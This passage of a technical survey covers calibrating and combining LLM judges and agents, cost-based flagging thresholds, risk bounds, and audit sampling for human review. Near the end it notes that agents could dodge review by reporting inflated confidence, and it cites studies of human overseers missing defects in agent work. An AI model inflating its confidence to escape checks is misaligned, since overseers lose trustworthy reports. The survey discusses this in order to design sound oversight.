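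It can do so if the data record the right answer in the same position almost every time, because the curve then only has to learn to favor that position, regardless of the judges' outputs. Another of Li's results suggests the same explanation. Isotonic regression gave every pair the same probability and still reached a log loss of 0.001, the lowest that Li's cap of 99.9% allows. Li attributes this to overfitting, but a constant prediction can score that well only if nearly all the labels are the same. Li also checked that random labels gave a log loss of about 0.7, as expected. However, random labels put the right answer in both positions, so this check would not have exposed the problem.

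If this explanation is correct, the difference between 0.006 and 0.013 measures how close each curve came to certainty, not how much information the extra judges added. The theory of weighted votes is unaffected, but the four comparisons give it little support.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) ran a better test in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*. They showed seven judges every pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that always favored one position would be right half the time. Their best aggregation methods, chosen on separate validation data, had a log loss of 0.557 on LLMBar and 0.101 on RewardBench. These losses are about 46 and 17 times as high as Li's, though the panels differ.

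The next table gives Brier scores for three ways to combine the seven judges. Arena100K contains people's preferences between chatbot answers.

| Method | LLMBar | RewardBench | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, then isotonic regression | 0.245 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
| One accuracy per judge, then isotonic regression | 0.195 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Weights fitted jointly by logistic regression | 0.181 | 0.021 | 0.228 |

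On LLMBar, weighting the judges equally did barely better than predicting 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Learning one accuracy per judge helped a lot on LLMBar but hardly at all on the other two benchmarks. Fitting the weights jointly can help further because it gives less weight to judges that repeat one another.

This experiment supports Li's advice to keep weak judges, though less strongly. Using all seven judges worked at least as well as choosing the panel's size on validation data, on these three benchmarks and on a set of summaries. The advice fails for a method that learns a separate probability for every pattern of votes. That method usually did better with two to four judges. With three possible verdicts (first, second or tie), seven judges can produce 2,187 patterns, too many to learn from a few hundred labels.

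### Labels, stable biases and judges that add something

Li reports that the full panel's log loss on JudgeBench fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30. The sudden drop may have the same cause as the low losses. Zhu and colleagues found a gradual improvement on LLMBar, where the Brier score fell from 0.221 with 20 labels for fitting to 0.183 with 300. Choosing a method took another 200 labels. A version that used labels only for the final curve scored 0.238. It estimated the judges' reliability from their agreement, as Dawid and Skene's method does.

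The effect of a judge's bias on its accuracy also has to stay the same after the coordinator measures it. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and the coordinator gives the judge a weight of 0.85 based on a benchmark where the longer answer is better 70% of the time. If the longer answer is better only 30% of the time in actual use, the weight should be −0.85, and keeping it at 0.85 makes every vote count in the wrong direction. Reversing a weak judge's vote carries the same risk.

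Shin and Sala (2026) measure such biases directly in *VoirDire*. They change the formatting, length or order of some answers while trying to keep the quality the same, and have the judges score both versions. The method then gives less weight to patterns of scores that shift with these changes. With 20 small open models as judges, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 65.8%, compared with 57.7% for a majority vote and 60.5% for the best earlier method they tried.

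Judges that share a bias add little information to one another's votes. Kohli estimated that the nine judges in the experiment described earlier provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. To check for redundancy on JudgeBench, Li sorted the 38 judges into nine families, such as models from the same developer, and kept only the most accurate judge in each. Log loss rose from 0.0157 to 0.0185, which Li takes as evidence that the related judges still added information. Li also tested all 511 possible panels of the nine remaining judges, and none did better than the full nine. Both checks used the same labels and the same kind of curve as the main comparison, so they have the same weakness.

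In the main experiments, the full panel beat the smaller panels on every benchmark except LLMBar, where the ten most accurate judges did very slightly better. The full panel included the two judges with accuracies below 50% and one whose verdict Li's program could read on only 54% of the pairs.

Li also tried to improve predictions on six sets of subjective preferences by weighting comparisons by clues such as the rater's English proficiency. The best clue changed log loss by no more than 0.0002 on four sets, and the weighting made predictions worse on the other two. These results concern the reliability of individual comparisons, so they do not show whether a full panel beats the top five on matters of taste.

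### Votes without confidence

Li's method learns one accuracy per judge and ignores any confidence the judge states, so all of a judge's votes count equally. This is reasonable when judges compare two answers in random order, but it can discard useful information when they look for hallucinations. On RAGTruth, GPT-6 Luna's verdicts were right 54% of the time. With a single accuracy for this judge, either verdict would multiply the odds in its favor by only about 1.2.

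The coordinator can learn much more from GPT-6 Luna's two error rates. The model calls 30% of clean responses clean but only 2% of hallucinated ones, so a "clean" verdict multiplies the odds that the response is clean by about 15. A "hallucinated" verdict multiplies the odds of a hallucination by only 1.4 (0.98 / 0.70), which raises the probability from 35% to 43%. That verdict is wrong more often than right, but the coordinator should not reverse it, because it is still weak evidence of a hallucination.

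Stated confidence can refine the weights in the same way. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time overall, but 85% when it reports high confidence and 55% when it reports low confidence, and it uses each level equally often. Its vote should have a weight of 1.73 when it reports high confidence and 0.20 when it reports low confidence, instead of 0.85 every time. This amounts to giving the judge its own calibration curve and using the corrected log-odds as the weight.

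*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) describes a related approach that combines confidence scores from several sources, including language models acting as judges. The user grades a set of answers for hallucination and tunes one weight per source, either before choosing the threshold for flagging answers or together with it. Each weight can reflect how useful that source's scores are, but it cannot replace a calibration curve.

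## Deciding which answers to flag

Once a coordinator has a probability that an answer is right, it needs a threshold below which it flags the answer. The threshold depends on two costs. Let C be the cost of a wrong answer that reaches the user, R the cost of a review, and p the probability that the answer is right. Releasing the answer unchecked costs (1 − p) × C on average. Checking it costs R, if the reviewer catches every error. The coordinator should therefore flag the answer when

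(1 − p) × C > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R / C

If the loss is 20 for an error and 3 for a review, the threshold is 1 − 3/20, or 85%. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) traces this kind of rule to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

The rule fails if p is an agent's uncorrected confidence. When agent A from the earlier example states 90%, its answer passes, although A is right only 60% of the time when it states 90%. The expected loss is 8, while a review costs 3. When agent B states 70%, the coordinator flags the answer, at a review cost of 3, to avoid an expected loss of only 2, because B is right 90% of the time when it states 70%. Correcting each agent's confidence separately reverses both decisions. The table applies the 85% threshold to all 400 answers in the example.

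| Confidence used | Answers flagged | Errors released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (release everything) | 0 | 140 | 2,800 |
| As stated | 300 | 40 | 1,700 |
| Pooled correction | 400 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Each agent's overall accuracy | 400 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Agent-specific correction | 300 | 10 | 1,100 |

Using stated confidence to decide which answers to flag costs more here than checking every answer. The agent-specific correction flags the same number of answers as stated confidence but releases a quarter as many errors. It saves only 100 compared with checking every answer, because B's 70% answers are the only group above the threshold. If a review cost 1, the threshold would be 95%, every group would fall below it, and the correction would save nothing.

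### Reviewers who miss errors

If a reviewer catches only a share s of the errors, a check is worth less and the threshold falls to 1 − R / (s × C). With the same costs, the threshold is 75% for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and 55% for one who catches a third. In the second case, only the answers that A gave with 70% confidence are still worth checking. A less reliable reviewer should check fewer answers, even though more errors will reach users.

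In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw work done by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

Missed errors also distort the calibration record, because the reviewer labels those answers as right. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time and the reviewer misses 40% of its errors. The record will show the agent as right 76% of the time, and a curve fitted to it will be 16 points too high.

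Reviewers may also miss more errors when they have more to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this for people who approve or reject the actions of coding agents, and concludes that escalating more actions can make a policy less safe. Suppose a reviewer of A's and B's answers catches 90% of the errors when checking 100 answers, but only 40% when checking 300. The reviewer would find 54 of the 60 errors in the worst 100 answers, but only 52 of the 130 errors in the worst 300. These catch rates are invented, and the paper's conclusions also come from a model of fatigue, not from observed reviewers.

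### Coverage and risk

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of answers that the coordinator releases without a check. It should also lower risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. For A and B, the risk at each level of coverage is:

| Coverage | Stated confidence | Pooled binning | Agent-specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 32.5% | 20% |
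| 75% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| 100% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If a coordinator ranks answers by stated confidence, releasing fewer of them makes the released ones less accurate, because it withholds A's overconfident answers last. With the agent-specific correction, it can release half the answers if a 20% risk is acceptable. The shared predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models also allowed more answers to be released at the same risk.

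If the confidence is calibrated, the risk equals 1 minus the average confidence of the released answers. At 50% coverage, the corrected values are 90% and 70%, which average 80%, and the actual risk is 20%, as expected. With stated confidence at 25% coverage, the same calculation would give a risk of 10%, but the true risk is 40%.

*Proxy Confidence* (2026) measures the trade-off between accuracy and the share of answers accepted for agents that call software tools. The agents' token probabilities were hidden, so the method used those of a second model. Accepting only the half of the answers with the highest confidence raised accuracy by 5 points on one set of tool calls (BFCL) and by 16 on another (xLAM). On tau2, scored by whether the agent completed the whole task, the gain was 9.5 points.

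### Agents that learn when to abstain

Agents can also do the filtering themselves. In Karge's model, agents vote on whether a claim is true. Each agent first works through practice questions to learn how reliable it is, then votes only if it is confident enough in its reliability.

Each agent describes its reliability with a Beta distribution, which has one count for successes and one for failures. An agent that starts with one of each and then gets three answers right and two wrong has counts of 4 and 3. Its confidence is the probability that its reliability is above 50%. For these counts, that equals the chance of getting at most three heads in six tosses of a fair coin:

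(1 + 6 + 15 + 20) / 64 = 42/64, or about 0.66

The agent votes if the threshold is 0.5 and abstains if it is 0.75. With counts of 20 and 15, the estimated reliability is the same 57%, but the confidence rises to 0.80 because the record is longer. This confidence is the probability that the agent is better than chance, not the probability that an answer is right. An agent that is right 55% of the time will, after enough practice, be almost certain that it is better than chance, and it will vote. To apply the cost rule, the agent would have to calculate the probability that its reliability exceeds 85%, which is possible with this model.

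Karge tested the gate in simulated groups where half the agents were right 75% of the time and half 35%. Each agent answered 19 practice questions. At a threshold of 0.5, an agent votes only if it got at least ten right. About 99% of the strong agents pass and only 9% of the weak ones, so the average accuracy of the voters rises from 55% to 72%. In a group of 50, the chance that the majority accepts a false claim, which Karge calls collective hallucination, falls from about 18% to less than 1%. If the threshold is very high, even strong agents stop voting and the group does worse.

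Karge also proves an upper bound on collective hallucination. The bound shrinks exponentially with the square of the expected lead of right votes over wrong ones, divided by a term that grows with the number of agents and practice questions. For the same 50 agents, the bound is 83%, so it guarantees little. Lowering it to 5% would take nearly 800 agents. Because the agents' final votes are independent in the model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities, applies to them directly and gives a tighter bound of 25% for 50 agents.

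A second theorem states that the group's success rate approaches 100% as agents join. It requires that average reliability stay above 50% by some margin and that competent agents always have some minimum chance of voting. These conditions are not enough if agents use different thresholds. Suppose 50 weak agents always vote and 50 strong ones vote about one time in ten. Together they cast, on average, 21 right votes and 34 wrong ones, and adding agents in the same proportions makes the group more likely to be wrong. The theorem does hold if all agents start with the same counts and use the same threshold.

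The assumptions of fixed reliability and independent errors fit language models poorly. Suppose four fifths of the questions are about capitals and the rest are about birthdays, and every agent gets 90% of the capitals right but only 20% of the birthdays. Each agent is right 76% of the time overall and passes the gate. A large group will get nearly every capital right and nearly every birthday wrong, so its accuracy will stay at about 80% even if more agents join. All the agents are weak on birthdays, so their errors are not independent across the whole set of questions.

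The gate cannot help with this because it filters whole agents, not single answers. It depends only on an agent's record, so an agent that passes votes on questions about both birthdays and capitals. It would also keep or drop all of A's answers together, without separating those that are right 60% of the time from those that are right 40% of the time.

Karge tested the theory only in simulations and left experiments with language models to future work. The agents in the model also learn whether their answer was right even when they abstained. A real coordinator would have to pay someone to check those answers.

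### A threshold with a statistical bound

A coordinator may have a limit on risk instead of a penalty for each error. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, set a threshold that keeps the expected false discovery rate below a chosen limit. The false discovery rate is the share of accepted claims that are false, which is the risk from the previous section applied to claims.

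Their method has two parts. The first lowers a claim's confidence when the agents disagree more about the facts. The second, a general procedure called Learn-Then-Test, chooses the threshold from labeled claims. In outline, it works like this:

1. List several candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, count the false claims among the labeled claims it would accept.
3. Calculate how likely so low a count would be if the true rate were above the limit.
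4. Keep the thresholds for which this is very unlikely, after allowing for the number of thresholds tried, and use the one that accepts the most claims.

A strict limit on the rate of false claims requires many labeled examples. To show with 95% statistical confidence that a single threshold keeps the rate among accepted claims below 2%, the coordinator needs 149 labeled accepted claims with none false, or 236 with one false.

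At a limit of 2%, the method accepted 71.7% of true claims (its recall), compared with 47.4% for simpler baselines. Out of 1,000 true claims, a person would have to check 283 instead of 526. The disagreement penalty helps by moving false claims down the ranking, so a more lenient threshold can pass the test.

The penalty cannot lower the confidence of a false claim that every agent accepts. Such claims still count in the second part, where they make the threshold stricter. But the bound holds only for claims like the labeled ones. If a new subject produces more shared errors, or if a developer updates one of the agents, the threshold must be set again with new labels. The bound also applies to the average over all claims, so the rate can exceed 2% on some topics.

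Bounds of this kind can be very conservative. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), several agents discuss a question, and the system either acts on their answer or defers to someone else. Each cell in the table gives the rate of wrong actions, followed by the share of questions on which the system acted.

| Allowed rate of wrong actions | MMLU-Pro | ARC (school science) | BIG-Bench Hard |
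|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 15% | 0.6% / 29.8% | 0% / 0% | 1.1% / 74.9% |
| 20% | 1.5% / 48.8% | 2.3% / 74.4% | 2.0% / 80.3% |
| 30% | 3.1% / 64.1% | 3.9% / 97.3% | 2.8% / 84.0% |

The system never exceeded its limit on wrong actions, but it stayed so far below it that the limit is a poor guide to its behavior. A user who wanted at most 10% wrong actions would have gotten no actions, even though a limit of 30% produced fewer than 4% wrong actions. On MuSR, a fourth benchmark with fewer questions and more errors, the system deferred every time.

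A system can also easily achieve a low false discovery rate by accepting very few answers. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* used five advanced models to test groups of models that check scientific claims. The groups often returned "uncertain" instead of a verdict that might be wrong, so they failed to confirm many more true claims. A risk bound is therefore not very informative without the corresponding coverage or recall.

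### Spending a fixed number of checks

Often the number of answers people have time to check sets the threshold, rather than a price or a limit on risk. The coordinator then flags that many answers, starting with the lowest confidence, so only the ranking matters. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recommends fixing the number of checks first, testing the ranking on labeled outputs, and measuring the errors left among the released answers. Counting only the errors that reviewers find would miss wrong answers with high confidence, because reviewers never see them.

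*Proxy Confidence* tested whether checking the tool call with the lowest confidence repairs more errors than checking a random one. It planted an error in an agent's series of tool calls and allowed one check per series. Checking the lowest-confidence call repaired the error 92% of the time on the xLAM benchmark, compared with 42% for a random call. On the NESTFUL benchmark, the figures were 65% and 40%.

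Checking the least confident answers can also find fewer errors than checking at random, as it did for A and B. Whether this happens depends on how much the agents' biases differ. If both agents were overconfident by 30 points, A's worst answers would still have the lowest confidence, and the reviewer would find 60 errors in 100 checks instead of 30. A's worst answers are right 40% of the time and B's 70%, so the same is true as long as A's bias exceeds B's by less than 30 points. With a larger difference, such as the 50 points in the example, B's worst answers have the lowest confidence and random checking finds more errors.

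Differences that large occur in practice, for example between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o in Lee's test with handwritten exam answers. If each agent reports nearly the same confidence every time, the ranking depends almost entirely on which agent's usual confidence is lower. All the checks then go to that agent's answers, even though it may be the more accurate agent. Correcting each agent's average confidence is enough to prevent this.

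### Sampling from every confidence level

Flagging the least confident answers finds errors efficiently, but it makes an agent look less accurate than it is if accuracy is judged from the flagged answers. Suppose an agent gives 800 answers with high confidence, of which 90% are right, and 200 with low confidence, of which 50% are right. Its accuracy is 82%. A reviewer who checks 180 of the low-confidence answers and 20 of the high-confidence ones will find about 54% of them right.

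Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, correct this by drawing a random sample at each confidence level and weighting the results by the size of the level:

estimated accuracy = Σ (share of all answers at the level) × (accuracy in the level's sample)

In the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 82%. The stated confidence is used only to sort the answers into groups, so it does not have to be calibrated. But the random draw is essential. Without it, if 161 of 200 checked answers out of 8,000 are right, we know only that the accuracy of the full set is between 2% and 99.5%.

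If the reviewer checks 180 low-confidence answers and 20 high-confidence ones, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points. Dividing the 200 checks in proportion to the size of each group (40 and 160) lowers the standard error to 2.2 points.

Choi and colleagues found the same pattern by simulating audits of GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 points when each confidence level got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when the checks were proportional. Choosing 200 answers without looking at confidence would give a typical error of about 2.8 points. Sorting by confidence therefore reduced the error slightly when the checks were proportional, but increased it considerably when they were equal, because GPT-5.5 seldom used the lower levels.

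The audits are needed because stated confidence was a poor substitute for them. Choi and colleagues also gave eight models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with images from the MMMU-Pro benchmark, and all eight were overconfident on average. Average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 59.6 points for the most overconfident model. Since accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 63.5% across the models, the most overconfident one must have had an average stated confidence of at least 86.8% and an accuracy of at most 40.4%. Flagging answers with stated confidence below 85% would probably be of little use for that model. The study scored answers as right or wrong and did not label hallucinations.

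A second model can replace some of the human checks, but its errors need correcting too. If it accepts a share q of the answers, and human labels show that it accepts a share s of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, then

estimated accuracy = (q − α) / (s − α)

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers (s) and 40% of wrong ones (α). If it accepted 60% of an agent's answers (q), the agent's estimated accuracy would be (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.84 − 0.40), or about 45%. Dividing by the difference, 0.44, more than doubles any sampling error in q.

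This correction uses so many human labels that the second model seldom saves any. Choi and colleagues compared 56 combinations of agent and judge on each benchmark. Even if the judge's work were free and unlimited, only six combinations on MMLU-Pro needed fewer human labels than a random audit, and none did on MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a random audit. Marking all of those answers right would have been correct about 81% of the time.

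### Checking answers below suspicion

The corrections need fresh labels, but flagging supplies them only for answers whose corrected confidence is below the threshold. In the example with A and B, the 85% threshold releases every answer that B gives with 70% confidence, because the coordinator corrects 70% to 90%. If B's developer updates the model and those answers become right only 60% of the time, the coordinator will keep making the same correction because it receives no labels for them.

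Flagging can also bias the labels that the coordinator gets. Suppose the coordinator sends the answers B gives with 70% confidence to a person only when another agent disagrees. Of 100 answers at this confidence level, 20 are disputed, and 14 of those are right. Of the 80 undisputed answers, 76 are right. B's accuracy at this level is therefore 90%, but a curve fitted only to the checked answers would estimate it at 70%. The coordinator would then start flagging answers that it should release.

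Checking a small random sample of the unflagged answers solves both problems, but each label from that sample then needs a larger weight. Suppose the coordinator checks all 400 flagged answers and finds 150 errors, then checks 30 of the 600 unflagged ones (5%) and finds three. Each unflagged check represents 20 answers, so the estimate is 60 errors among the unflagged answers and 210 out of 1,000 overall. Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be 36% instead of 21%.

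*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the conditions for such an audit: every answer must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, the draws must be independent, and the human labels must be valid. Additional judges cannot replace the missing labels without further assumptions, such as that three judges err independently.

The random checks catch some errors, which offsets part of their cost. With the same costs as before, checking an answer that is right 90% of the time costs 3 and saves 2 on average, so the 30 checks have a net cost of 30. If the accuracy of the unflagged answers fell to 60% and the coordinator did not detect the drop, each answer would lose 8 on average, whereas reviewing it would cost 3. Over 600 answers, the avoidable loss would be 3,000. A coordinator that refits its curves whenever it finds eight or more errors in 30 checks would catch such a drop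 about 96% of the time and refit unnecessarily less than 1% of the time.

Random checks also matter when agents gain from being selected. The payment rule from Zhou and colleagues' study of strategic reporting keeps reports honest only if the chance of a check does not depend on the report. Flagging by confidence breaks that condition, since an agent can avoid review by reporting higher confidence. The coordinator would have to base payments on the random sample alone and use the flagged answers only to catch errors.

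Detecting a change in an agent's error rate takes more random checks when the change is small or the errors are rare. *The Verification Tax* (2026) examines the problem of rare errors. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes roughly ten times as many checks as detecting a rise from 10% to 20%. A coordinator that releases nearly everything from a very accurate agent therefore needs a large sample to detect that the agent has become worse.
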